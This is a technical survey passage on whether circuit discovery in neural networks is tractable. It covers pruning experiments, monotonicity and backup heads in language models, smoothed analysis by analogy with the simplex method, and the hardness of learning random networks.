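### Experiments on small vision models

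Hadad and colleagues ran greedy pruning on four small vision models, with neurons or convolutional filters as the components. One version checked faithfulness on three sample inputs, with the removed components set to zero. The other used a verifier to certify faithfulness on every input within a small distance of the samples. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per model, and "robust" means the circuit found from samples also passed the verifier's test.

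| Model's task | Components | Kept, samples only | Robust | Kept, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

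Certification added at most about three components on average, but pruning with samples took under a second. The increase in size also depends on how wide the region is. Widening it fivefold on MNIST increased the certified circuits to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so few neurons were pruned.

The experiments tested minimality on 50 MNIST images, using the strict definition of faithfulness and blocking sets of up to three neurons. Binary search was fastest and left the largest circuits, greedy pruning left smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was slowest. Some greedy circuits were the same size as the lower bound, so they were minimum circuits if faithfulness was monotonic. The experiments did not check closure, which the proof of monotonicity requires. A faithful circuit smaller than the bound would have refuted monotonicity. None appeared, but this is weak evidence for monotonicity because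 greedy pruning examines few of the possible circuits.

These results don't guarantee that greedy pruning runs in polynomial time. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a linear number of calls to the verifier can still take exponential time. Checking a list of samples is fast, but the monotonicity theorem doesn't apply to such checks.

### Cancellation and backup in trained networks

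Cancellation can make greedy pruning arbitrarily bad. Hadad and colleagues construct a network that computes

$$f(x)=x+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1, with a separate hidden unit for each term. Removing any one unit changes the output, so greedy pruning keeps all $2m+1$, although the unit that computes $x$ is enough.

Backup components leave faithfulness monotonic. If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, adding the second to a circuit that contains the first does no harm, but the network has more than one subset-minimal circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and adders, and point out that a smallest faithful circuit keeps only one input of each OR gate. A pruned circuit can therefore be subset-minimal and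 still omit part of the mechanism. Monotonicity can fail when components work against each other. If two components each add 1 to a score and a third subtracts 1, the full network scores 1. One positive component alone matches that score, but adding the other raises it to 2 and makes the circuit less faithful.

Trained language models contain both backup and opposition. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate, and that late MLP layers reduce the probability of the model's most likely next word. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text, and found imperfect compensation for many heads in the later layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation occurs because a later component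 constantly pushes against an earlier one, and ablating the earlier one removes that push. If this is right, some apparently harmless backup is the kind of opposition that can violate monotonicity.

Circuits that outperform the full network are more direct evidence of opposition. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) scores how strongly a model prefers the right label after seeing examples in its prompt. On one type of label, the intact model scored 0.55. A circuit of 79 heads scored 0.28 lower, but one of 189 heads scored 0.89, so the heads outside the larger circuit must on balance lower the score. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues report similar overshooting in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026).

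They also show that backup heads mislead methods that test one component at a time. Patching the primary heads, which normally supply the name, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by only 0.14 because backup heads took over, while patching the backups reduced it by 0.74. When they held sampled downstream heads at their normal values to limit this compensation, the effects became 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. A greedy method relying on the first measurements could easily delete the primary heads first.

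None of these studies measures how often adding a component makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) came closest in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, where they added connections to circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models in order of estimated importance. They describe faithfulness on a single prompt as highly non-monotonic, because a small circuit can match the network's output by coincidence. Faithfulness averaged over many prompts was closer to monotonic. However, a ranking produces only one sequence of nested circuits, while the condition covers every pair of nested circuits.

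In a small set of heads, every violation of monotonicity can be counted. Measurements by He and colleagues cover every subset of 14 heads, which gives 114,688 cases of adding one head to a subset that could be checked. Strict monotonicity probably fails in large language models, so a more useful theorem would use the amount of cancellation in the network to bound how many unnecessary components greedy pruning keeps.

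### Sparse, nearly linear dependence

Another property that could make the search easy is that each component depends on only a few earlier ones, in a roughly linear way. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, build a method called CircuitLasso on this idea. It runs the model on many prompts, records the activations in a matrix $X$, and predicts each component from those in earlier layers by solving

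$$\min_A\;\|X-A^{\top}X\|_F^2+\lambda\|A\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients in $A$, which drives most of them to zero. The nonzero coefficients become the circuit's connections. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and the method doesn't need to search over subsets.

Yin and colleagues prove results only about running time. A standard algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of the best objective value in a number of steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and under stated conditions their method is faster than a refined version of edge attribution patching. They don't prove that it finds the right connections. Proving that would require the recorded components to include every relevant cause, the errors to be independent and the relationships to be linear, and they say that all three conditions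 hold only approximately in transformers.

The evidence for CircuitLasso's accuracy is empirical. On 17 benchmark tasks with known circuits, its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 for the refined attribution method, and it took 16 seconds while the attribution method took 49. A nonlinear version reduced the difference only to 2.84, which suggests that the linear approximation loses little accuracy on these models. But 16 of the 17 tasks use synthetic transformers, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary trained networks.

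Redundancy is an obstacle here too. In the six-component example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are equal on every input, so it is impossible to tell from recorded activations which one a later component uses. Correlation can also produce false connections. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and think it probably arose because the two ideas appear together in the training text.

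## Can smoothed analysis explain circuit discovery as it explained the simplex method?

Greedy pruning is provably good only on networks with a property such as monotonicity, which large language models probably lack. Smoothed analysis assumes no such property. It adds a little random noise to the weights of a worst-case network. If slight noise makes circuits in hard networks easy to find, that could explain why researchers rarely encounter such networks. This kind of explanation worked for the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm.

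### Why the simplex method is fast

A linear program asks for values of $d$ variables that maximise a linear objective and satisfy $n$ linear inequalities:

$$\max_x\; c^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax\le b.$$

The allowed points form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Each move is a pivot step, and a pivot rule determines which edge to take when several would improve the objective.

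*Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2025) reports that the number of pivot steps in practice grows roughly in proportion to $d+n$. In the worst case, every variant studied so far needs more than polynomially many steps. The classic bad input is the Klee–Minty cube, a $d$-dimensional cube deformed so that the method visits all $2^d$ corners (illustrated in Koreček's handout *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*). Average-case analyses gave polynomial bounds for random linear programs, but random programs tend to have properties that typical ones lack.

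As Roughgarden (2009), in *Smoothed Analysis*, writes it, the smoothed complexity of an algorithm $A$ on inputs of size $n$ is

$$\sup_{z}\;\mathbb E_{r}\big[\mathrm{cost}(A,\;z+\sigma r)\big],$$

where $z$ ranges over all inputs of that size, $r$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its magnitude. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero the formula approaches worst-case analysis, and as $\sigma$ grows the noise swamps $z$ and the formula approaches average-case analysis. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this quantity is at most a polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$. The inputs need a fixed scale, because otherwise the adversary could multiply every number by a huge factor and make the noise irrelevant. For linear programs, each row of $A$ together with its entry of $b$ has length at most 1.

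Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. Later work lowered the bound, most recently *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025). The last column of the table gives the value of each formula for $d=100$, $n=200$ and $\sigma=10^{-8}$.

| Source of the bound | Pivot steps, constants omitted | Example |
|---|---|---|
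| Worst case, many pivot rules | $2^d$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Spielman and Teng | $d^{55}n^{86}\sigma^{-30}+d^{70}n^{86}$ | $10^{548}$ |
| Best bound before Huiberts and colleagues | $\sigma^{-2}d^{2}\sqrt{\log n}$ | $2\times10^{20}$ |
| Huiberts and colleagues | $\sigma^{-3/2}d^{13/4}\log^{5/4}n$ | $3\times10^{19}$ |
| Bach and Huiberts | $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}\log^{7/4}n$ | $6\times10^{10}$ |

At this size the original bound is far worse than the exponential one. The original bound mattered because it was polynomial, which showed that the bad inputs are fragile under small random changes. Even the newest bound is about 200 million times the few hundred steps expected from practice. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no pivot rule can improve the dependence on $\sigma$ by more than a logarithmic factor. They surround a ball with so many constraints that every edge of the resulting polyhedron is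 short, even after noise is added, so any path from one side to the other needs many steps.

In the usual proof, as Roughgarden describes it, the analyst finds a property of the input that makes the algorithm fast, then shows that noise makes the property likely. His simplest example is the perceptron, an algorithm that searches for a plane separating two groups of points. It makes at most $1/\gamma^2$ corrections, where $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance from a separating plane to the nearest point. An adversary can put all $n$ points almost on the plane, but noise of size $\sigma$ pushes them off it and creates the margin the algorithm needs. The probability that any point ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the plane is at most proportional to $n\varepsilon/\sigma$.

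### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Until November 2026, a better pivot rule might have made the simplex method polynomial on every input, which would have explained its speed without noise. This possibility depended on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which states that a polynomial in $d$ and $n$ bounds $\Delta(d,n)$. Here $\Delta(d,n)$ is the largest number of edges that may separate two corners of a bounded polyhedron with $d$ dimensions and $n$ sides (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

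On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, showing that some polyhedra have two corners that are more than polynomially many edges apart. If the simplex method starts at one and the optimum is at the other, it needs more than polynomially many steps under every pivot rule, even one that always follows a shortest path. Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no simplex method restricted to exact corners can run in polynomial time on every input.

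The disproof has little practical effect. Huiberts cites an AI system's estimate that the smallest polyhedron in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Many real solvers also slightly alter the problem's bounds or costs before or during the search, rather than keeping to exact corners. Huiberts and her co-authors had already proved a polynomial running time for a method that alters the bounds. Together with the disproof, that result shows that such alterations can turn a superpolynomial search into a polynomial one.

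Linear programming is an easy problem, though, because the ellipsoid and interior-point methods solve every linear program in polynomial time. Smoothed analysis only had to explain why one algorithm, the simplex method, rarely encounters the inputs that make it slow. To explain circuit discovery, it would have to show that noise makes an NP-hard problem easy.

### Real inputs and analysis "by the book"

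Smoothed analysis may be an incomplete explanation even for the simplex method. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes three mismatches between the theory and real linear programs. Fewer than 1% of the entries in real programs are nonzero, but Gaussian noise makes every entry nonzero. The theory also predicts that noisier data speed up the method, yet solver manuals recommend full-precision data because rounding causes trouble. In some real programs, changing the entries by one part in 10,000 greatly alters the set of allowed solutions, so the entries must be more accurate than the noise model assumes.

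Their alternative, "by the book" analysis, starts with how people actually use the algorithm. They read textbooks, solver manuals and source code, and interviewed developers of seven software packages. Only then did they choose their assumptions. Solvers typically accept a solution that violates a constraint by about $10^{-6}$, and some deliberately perturb the problem by a similar amount. Bach and colleagues put both practices into their model and left the constraint matrix untouched, so sparse programs stay sparse. With plausible constants for the other quantities, they obtain a bound of

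$$O\!\left(\frac{d^2 n\,\ln(n/\tau)^{1.5}}{\sqrt{\tau}}\right)$$

pivot steps, where $\tau$ is the solver's tolerance.

One of those other quantities measures the width of the allowed region. Bach and colleagues estimated it on a standard set of 240 benchmark problems and got results for 169, of which 102 had an average below 100. They acknowledge that the theorem still assumes a pivot rule and a starting procedure that differ from common practice.

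A similar study of ACDC would first record the tolerance, deletion order and type of ablation that researchers use. It would then measure which quantities stay small in trained networks, before anyone tried to prove a theorem from them. ACDC's tolerance is a promising place to start because the simplex result relied heavily on a tolerance.

### Two warnings about convenient distributions

A distribution can make a hard problem easy for an uninteresting reason. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (Bläser and Manthey, 2012) gives an example with graph colouring, the problem of deciding whether $k$ colours are enough to give any two vertices joined by an edge different colours. This problem is NP-complete for every $k\ge3$. The noise adds or removes each possible edge with probability $\varepsilon$. The algorithm looks for $k+1$ vertices that are all joined to one another, answers "no" if it finds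 them, and otherwise tries every colouring.

With $\varepsilon$ at least 0.1, the algorithm almost never has to try every colouring once the graph is large. For example, a graph with 200 vertices has about 65 million sets of four vertices. Even if the graph starts with no edges, noise at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is expected to connect about 65 of those sets completely. The resulting graph therefore almost certainly can't be coloured with $k=3$ colours, whatever the original graph was. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the definition that Bläser and Manthey use allows enough time to try every colouring. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show how to colour a graph that somebody cares about. Noise on a neural network could likewise make the search easy by erasing the circuit.

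Satisfiability shows the opposite danger, that random instances can be harder than practical ones. As the second section described, modern solvers take exponential time on standard random formulas but solve many large industrial ones, so a study of only the random formulas would have made the solvers look useless. Random weights could therefore be either harder or easier to search than trained ones, and a theorem about random weights is relevant only if trained networks share the property that its proof relies on.

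### Noise on a hard network

For circuits, the smoothed complexity of a search algorithm $A$ would be

$$\sup_{M,\,x,\,u}\;\mathbb E_{G}\big[\mathrm{time}_A(M+\sigma G,\;x,\;u)\big],$$

where $M$ is any network of $N$ neurons whose weights and biases are at most 1 in size, $x$ is the input, $u$ is the limit on the size of the circuit, and $G$ adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias. The algorithm must find a circuit that is faithful to the noisy network.

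A polynomial bound on this quantity faces a serious obstacle. The argument here derives from the clique construction of Adolfi and colleagues and is not a published theorem. In that construction, the output neuron is active only if at least $K=k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons are active, and a small enough faithful circuit exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of $k$ vertices.

The relevant quantity is the margin at the output neuron, which is how far its total is from the threshold. Lowering the output bias by one half, the repair from the second section, puts every circuit's total at least half a unit from the threshold. The same repair gives a margin to the vertex-cover network used in the approximation result of Adolfi and colleagues.

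Some neurons inside the clique network still have no margin. If a circuit keeps only one endpoint of an edge, the edge neuron's total is exactly 0, and noise can make the neuron slightly active. This does little harm because ReLU turns a small change in input into a small change in output, and only the output neuron makes a sudden jump.

Suppose the noise changes every weight and bias by at most $\eta$. On input 1, a vertex neuron's activation then changes by at most $2\eta$. An edge neuron receives signals from all $|V|$ vertex neurons, most of them through weights that used to be zero, so its activation changes by at most about $(|V|+5)\eta$. The output neuron adds up to $|E|$ edge neurons, and its total changes by at most about

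$$\big(|V||E|+6|E|+1\big)\,\eta .$$

With $\eta=1/N^2$ this is less than one half, so no circuit's output changes. The four-vertex example from the second section has ten neurons, and changing every weight and bias by 0.01 moves its output total by at most 0.42, which is less than the margin of 0.5.

The output bias is larger than 1, which breaks the rule about scale. Dividing the output neuron's weights and bias by $K$ fixes this without changing any output. The margin falls to $1/(2K)$, but noise of up to $1/N^3$ is still harmless. Any algorithm with polynomial smoothed complexity would then solve the clique problem as follows.

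1. Build the repaired and rescaled network for the given graph.
2. Add Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1/N^4$ to every weight and bias. A change larger than $1/N^3$ would be at least $N$ standard deviations, so it almost never happens. If it does, draw the noise again.
3. Run the algorithm on the noisy network. Its expected time is polynomial in $N$ and $1/\sigma=N^4$, and therefore polynomial in $N$.
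4. Answer "yes" if the algorithm finds a faithful circuit within the size limit, and "no" otherwise. The noise has not changed any circuit's output, so the answer is correct for the original graph.

This randomized procedure is always right, and on every graph it takes polynomial time on average. The problems with such algorithms form the class ZPP, which complexity theorists believe contains no NP-hard problem. If they are right, no algorithm for the circuit query has polynomial smoothed complexity. The same noise also leaves every circuit's output on input 0 unchanged, so the conclusion extends to the query that requires agreement on all binary inputs.

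Noise helps the perceptron by creating a margin. The clique network already has a margin, which protects it from the noise. Every network close enough to a hard one is therefore equally hard.

### The published theorem for discrete optimisation

Beier and Vöcking proved a theorem of this kind in 2006. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) presents it for problems that involve choosing the allowed combination of items with the smallest total weight. The adversary chooses which combinations are allowed and a probability distribution for each item's weight, with density at most $\phi$. The parameter $\phi$ corresponds to $1/\sigma$.

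Whether smoothed analysis helps depends on why the problem is hard. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it remains NP-hard when all its numbers are small integers. For example, the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. No algorithm for a strongly NP-hard problem has expected running time polynomial in the input size and $\phi$, unless ZPP contains all of NP. The proof is the same as the argument for circuits. With integer distances, two round trips of different length through $n$ cities differ by at least 1, so changing each distance by less than $1/(2n)$ can't make the longer one shorter than the other.

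The knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, behaves differently. It is NP-hard only if the numbers may be very large, as when the $i$-th item has weight and value $2^i$, and the difficulty then lies in the low-order digits. Bläser and Manthey point out that noise of size one over a polynomial preserves only about the first $\log n$ binary digits of a number. Scrambling the rest removes the difficulty, and a simple algorithm solves the noisy problem in expected time $O(n^3\phi)$.

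Beier and Vöcking showed that this division is general. A problem of this type has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when a randomised algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the values of its numbers, rather than in how many digits they have. The theorem doesn't cover circuit discovery directly, because there the noise passes through layers of neurons instead of entering a simple sum. But the clique network clearly belongs with the travelling salesman problem, because its original weights are all 0 or 1 and so have no low-order digits for noise to scramble.

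Röglin concludes from this that noise models in general leave the adversary in full control of a problem's combinatorial structure, whereas real problems often have structure that makes them easier. In a study of the German railway timetable, no pair of stations had more than eight connections worth considering for travellers who cared about time, fare and number of changes, far fewer than the smoothed bound allows.

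### Ways around the obstacle

Most weights in the clique network are zero, and these absent connections may have no counterpart in real networks. Linear programs also contain zeros, and Röglin describes a noise model by Brunsch and Röglin that lets the adversary keep chosen numbers at exactly zero. Keeping the absent connections at zero makes the obstacle worse, because the output total then changes by at most about $(8|E|+1)\eta$ and the clique network stays hard under much larger noise. Noise on every connection, which the argument above already allows for, is more favourable for circuit discovery. It may also be more realistic, since training from random starting weights rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero.

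Larger noise could change the answers in the clique network, but an adversary can make the network tolerate more noise relative to its size by padding it, as in the second section. Suppose the clique network has $m$ neurons, and the adversary adds neurons to its vertex layer until the total is $N=m^{40}$. Each extra neuron has a bias of $-1$ and no connections, so it stays off even after the noise is added and passes nothing on. The clique network tolerates noise with $\sigma=1/m^4=N^{-1/10}$. An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in $N$ at that noise level would therefore solve the clique problem in time polynomial in $m$. The same trick works for any other fixed negative power of $N$. The argument can fail only if the noise shrinks more slowly than every negative power of $N$, or doesn't shrink at all.

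Approximate faithfulness is more promising, but a tolerance alone doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose a circuit is faithful if its output total, before the final threshold, is within $\tau$ of the full network's. In the unscaled clique network with $\tau=|E|-K+\tfrac12$, a faithful circuit must still have at least $K$ active edge neurons, so circuit discovery is still the clique problem.

The margin argument no longer applies if the algorithm may miss the tolerance slightly. If some circuit of $u$ neurons is within $\tau$, the algorithm might be allowed to return any circuit of $u$ neurons within $1.1\,\tau$. For $k=100$, a circuit with 4,949 active edge neurons could then be as acceptable as one with 4,950, and finding it wouldn't reveal a clique. The approximation results of Adolfi and colleagues don't establish whether this relaxed query is hard, because they relax the size of the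 circuit but still require its output to match exactly. The query could be hard for some other reason, but it resembles what practical methods and linear-programming solvers do.

*A Robust Robust Optimization Result* (2011) suggests using such slack by adding a small random perturbation to the objective and solving the perturbed problem in expected polynomial time, in the hope that the solution is nearly optimal for the original. This works for problems like knapsack, whose perturbed versions are easy to solve. A researcher could add noise to a network's weights before searching for a circuit, then test the result on the original network. The method would need a proof that the noisy search is fast, and the margin argument rules out such a proof only for exact faithfulness.

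### Would a trained network survive the noise?

A smoothed theorem would be about noisy networks, so it would explain successful circuit discovery in trained networks only if those networks still worked after the noise was added. A rough calculation suggests that this severely limits the noise. If a neuron has $w$ inputs of size about 1, independent noise of size $\sigma$ on each weight changes its weighted sum by about $\sigma\sqrt{w}$. With 10,000 inputs, $\sigma=0.01$ changes the sum by about 1, which is as large as the sum itself in a network where these sums are about 1. Noise of $N^{-1/10}$, which still does not defeat the padded clique network, would be about 0.4 for $N=10{,}000$ and would change the sum by about 40.

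By this estimate, noise strong enough that the padding argument no longer applies would destroy a wide trained network long before it made the search easy. Correlated noise or a different scale of weights would change the estimate, so an experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could add increasing amounts of noise to a small trained network, find the exact minimum circuit each time, and record the running time, the accuracy and whether the circuit stays the same. The results would support smoothed analysis if the search became much faster while the accuracy and the circuit hardly changed.

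It is also unclear what the noise would represent. Bach and colleagues list three interpretations of the noise in linear programs: the fragility of worst-case inputs, rounding errors and measurement errors. The clique networks aren't fragile, and a researcher can read a trained network's stored weights exactly, without measurement error. Training does involve randomness, in the starting weights and the order of the data, but the proofs Röglin presents require each number to be random independently of the others, and training adjusts all the weights together to fit the same data.

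None of this rules out an average-case theorem. Bläser and Manthey show that a problem with polynomial smoothed complexity is also easy on average when the noise is at its strongest, so polynomial smoothed complexity is a stronger requirement than being easy on average. An algorithm could fail on every clique network and every network near one, but still succeed on almost every network with independent Gaussian weights.

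## Are networks with random weights easy to learn from examples?

The argument about noise leaves open what happens when the weights are entirely random. The best-developed average-case theory of such networks concerns a neighbouring problem, learning from examples. A hidden target network $f$ labels inputs $x$ that come from some distribution. An algorithm sees only the pairs $(x,f(x))$ and must return a function $h$ whose average squared error on new inputs,

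$$\mathbb E_x\big[(h(x)-f(x))^2\big],$$

is at most $\varepsilon$. The function $h$ can take any form, so the algorithm doesn't have to reconstruct the target network.

Some theorems show that random networks are hard to learn, and others show that they are easy. The difference often lies in whether the inputs may depend on the weights.

### An adversary who sees the weights

*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) studies networks with one hidden layer (depth 2). The network adds up the outputs of about $\log^2 n$ ReLU neurons, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and clips the total to between 0 and 1. The hidden neurons' weights are independent draws from a Gaussian, uniform or ±1 distribution. An adversary chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights. Under an assumption about random logical formulas, Daniely and Vardi prove that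 no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably get the squared error down to 1/10. This is a modest target, since always guessing 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/4.

The assumption is about K-SAT, the version of SAT with $K$ literals in each clause. A random formula with many more clauses than variables almost certainly has no solution. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every power $d$ there is some $K$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish random formulas with $n^d$ clauses from formulas that have a solution.

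Their proof disguises a hard network as a random one. Suppose a neuron has a secret weight $w$, either +1 or −1. Draw a Gaussian number $z$, replace the weight with $zw$ and replace the input $x$ with $x/z$. The product is still $wx$, so the label stays the same. But $zw$ has the same Gaussian distribution whichever sign $w$ had, and anyone can rescale the inputs without knowing $w$. The full proof uses a random invertible matrix $M$ in place of $z$:

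$$W^{\top}x=(MW)^{\top}(M^{\top})^{-1}x .$$

The proof starts from networks with ±1 weights that are already hard to learn. It structures $M$ so that $MW$ looks like a fresh random draw, which moves the difficulty from the weights to the inputs.

### Inputs fixed in advance

Random networks become much easier to learn if the input distribution is fixed before the weights are drawn. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves this for any constant depth and any input distribution on a sphere, with independent Gaussian weights and sufficiently wide layers. For each fixed error $\varepsilon$, its algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the proof needs no hardness assumption. The algorithm can be ordinary gradient-based training of a ReLU network.

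The proof replaces each neuron's nonlinear function with a polynomial and shows that, in a typical random network, the errors stay small from layer to layer. A typical random network of constant depth is therefore close to a polynomial whose degree doesn't grow with the size of the network, and such polynomials are easy to learn. But for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an average error of 0.1, the theorem's bound requires a degree of about 1,500, so the guarantee has little practical use.

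Constant depth also matters. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that the learnability of random networks with on/off neurons falls exponentially with depth. In its experiments, standard training methods learned shallow random networks, but their success dropped sharply as depth increased.

### Recovering the weights

Gaussian inputs sometimes allow an algorithm to recover the weights themselves. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, consider targets of the form

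$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Their algorithm multiplies each label by certain polynomials of the input and averages over the examples. The averages form tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers), and each hidden neuron contributes a simple term built from its weight vector $w_i$. If the weight vectors are linearly independent and no bias is very large, the algorithm can separate these terms and recover the weights. The running time is polynomial, but it grows as the vectors get closer to being linearly dependent.

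In the smoothed version, Gaussian noise on the weight vectors lets the algorithm handle many more neurons than inputs, up to roughly $d^{\ell}$ neurons for $d$ inputs and any constant $\ell$. It returns a network with low error and at most two extra hidden neurons.

In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, removed the condition on the weight vectors for networks with positive output weights and no biases. Their algorithm picks a random direction $u$ and uses the examples to estimate a matrix proportional to

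$$\sum_i a_i\,|w_i\cdot u|^{2p}\,w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

The large power amplifies the neurons that happen to align with $u$. If one neuron's alignment is twice another's, $p=10$ gives it about a million times the weight. The matrix's main direction then points roughly along that neuron's weight vector. The algorithm repeats this for many random directions, refines the candidates and discards duplicates. Earlier algorithms for such networks took more than polynomial time or needed strong conditions on the weights. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) obtained a similar result at almost the same time. It also covers labels that no such network fits exactly, with an error that grows with the mismatch.

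Positive output weights prevent the terms from cancelling. When the output weights have both signs, the fastest general algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite take time exponential in the number of hidden neurons. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that depth-2 networks are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs if the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. No one yet knows whether networks with output weights of both signs and no biases can be learned in polynomial time from noise-free labels.

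*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses random multi-layer networks about as wide as their input. It predicts that an ideal learner given about as many examples as the target network has weights can recover those weights, starting with the shallow layers. For some targets it also predicts a computational-statistical gap, meaning that practical training algorithms can get stuck at worse solutions than the ideal learner finds. Whether this happens depends partly on whether the output weights take only discrete values.

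### Why a third layer defeats the noise

If local pseudorandom generators exist, the smoothed guarantee for depth 2 doesn't extend to depth 3. Under that assumption, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) prove in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that no algorithm can learn every depth-3 network in time polynomial in the network's size, $1/\varepsilon$ and the inverse of the noise level, even when the inputs are Gaussian and every weight and bias has Gaussian noise added.

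A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Goldreich proposed the local generators used in this assumption. They compute each output bit by applying a fixed rule to $k$ seed bits at randomly chosen positions, where $k$ stays constant as the seed grows. The positions are public, but the seed is secret. A seed of $n$ bits gives $n^s$ output bits, so with $s=2$ a 1,000-bit seed gives a million. The assumption is that for every $s>1$ there is some choice of $k$ and rule for which no polynomial-time algorithm distinguishes the output from random bits with an advantage above 1/3.

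A good learner would break such a generator as follows.

1. Encode each list of positions as an input and label it with the corresponding output bit.
2. Run the learner on some of these examples and test its predictions on the rest.
3. If the predictions are accurate, conclude that the bits came from the generator.

A network with the seed written into its weights computes all the generator's labels, so the learner must predict new ones well. The test works because no learner can do this when the labels are truly random.

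Noise doesn't make the network easier to learn because the network has a margin, like the clique network. Each key neuron's total input is either at most −1 or at least 2, and the noise in the proof is small enough to change that total by at most 1/2. Daniely and colleagues also prove that learning is hard at depth 2 when the inputs are random bits with added noise instead of standard Gaussians.

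The evidence for local generators is that no known attack breaks the proposed rules, including one that combines XOR with a majority vote. Recent work, including *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), still relies on the assumption. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict this assumption or the one about random K-SAT, because both rule out only polynomial-time algorithms and the new 3-SAT algorithm takes longer than polynomial time.

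### Why the theorems are compatible

| Result | Depth and weights | Inputs | Error | Learnable in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | 2; independent Gaussian, uniform or ±1 | Adversary chooses after seeing the weights | 1/10 | No, if refuting random K-SAT is hard |
| Daniely and colleagues, random networks | Any constant; independent Gaussian, wide layers | Any distribution on a sphere, fixed before the weights | Any constant | Yes |
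| Awasthi and colleagues | 2; linearly independent, or arbitrary plus noise | Gaussian | Any $\varepsilon$ | Yes |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | 2; arbitrary, with positive output weights and no biases | Gaussian | Any $\varepsilon$ | Yes |
| Daniely and colleagues, smoothed networks | 3; arbitrary plus noise | Gaussian | $1/n$ | No, if local generators exist |
| Daniely and colleagues, smoothed networks | 2; arbitrary plus noise | Random bits plus noise | Adversary chooses $\varepsilon$ | No, if local generators exist |

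The first two rows both allow Gaussian weights, but they differ in whether the input distribution is chosen before or after the weights. The hardness proof requires inputs tailored to the weights, which is impossible if the input distribution is chosen first.

The two 2023 results by Daniely, Srebro and Vardi differ in the amount of randomness and in the accuracy required. The hardness result adds small noise to an adversary's network, which still works afterwards, while the positive result uses independent Gaussian weights, so nothing of an adversary's design remains. The hardness proof, at depth 3, requires the learner to reach an error of $1/n$, which shrinks as the network grows, whereas the positive result guarantees only a constant error.

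### From examples to weights

In circuit discovery, the researcher has the weights and can compute the output on any input and inspect every neuron. Query access falls between this and learning from examples: the algorithm receives the target's output on inputs it chooses. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that queries make depth-2 ReLU networks with biases and coefficients of both signs learnable in polynomial time. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) uses queries to recover the weights of certain multi-layer networks with polynomial activations. Under cryptographic assumptions, some constant-depth ReLU networks remain hard to learn even with queries.

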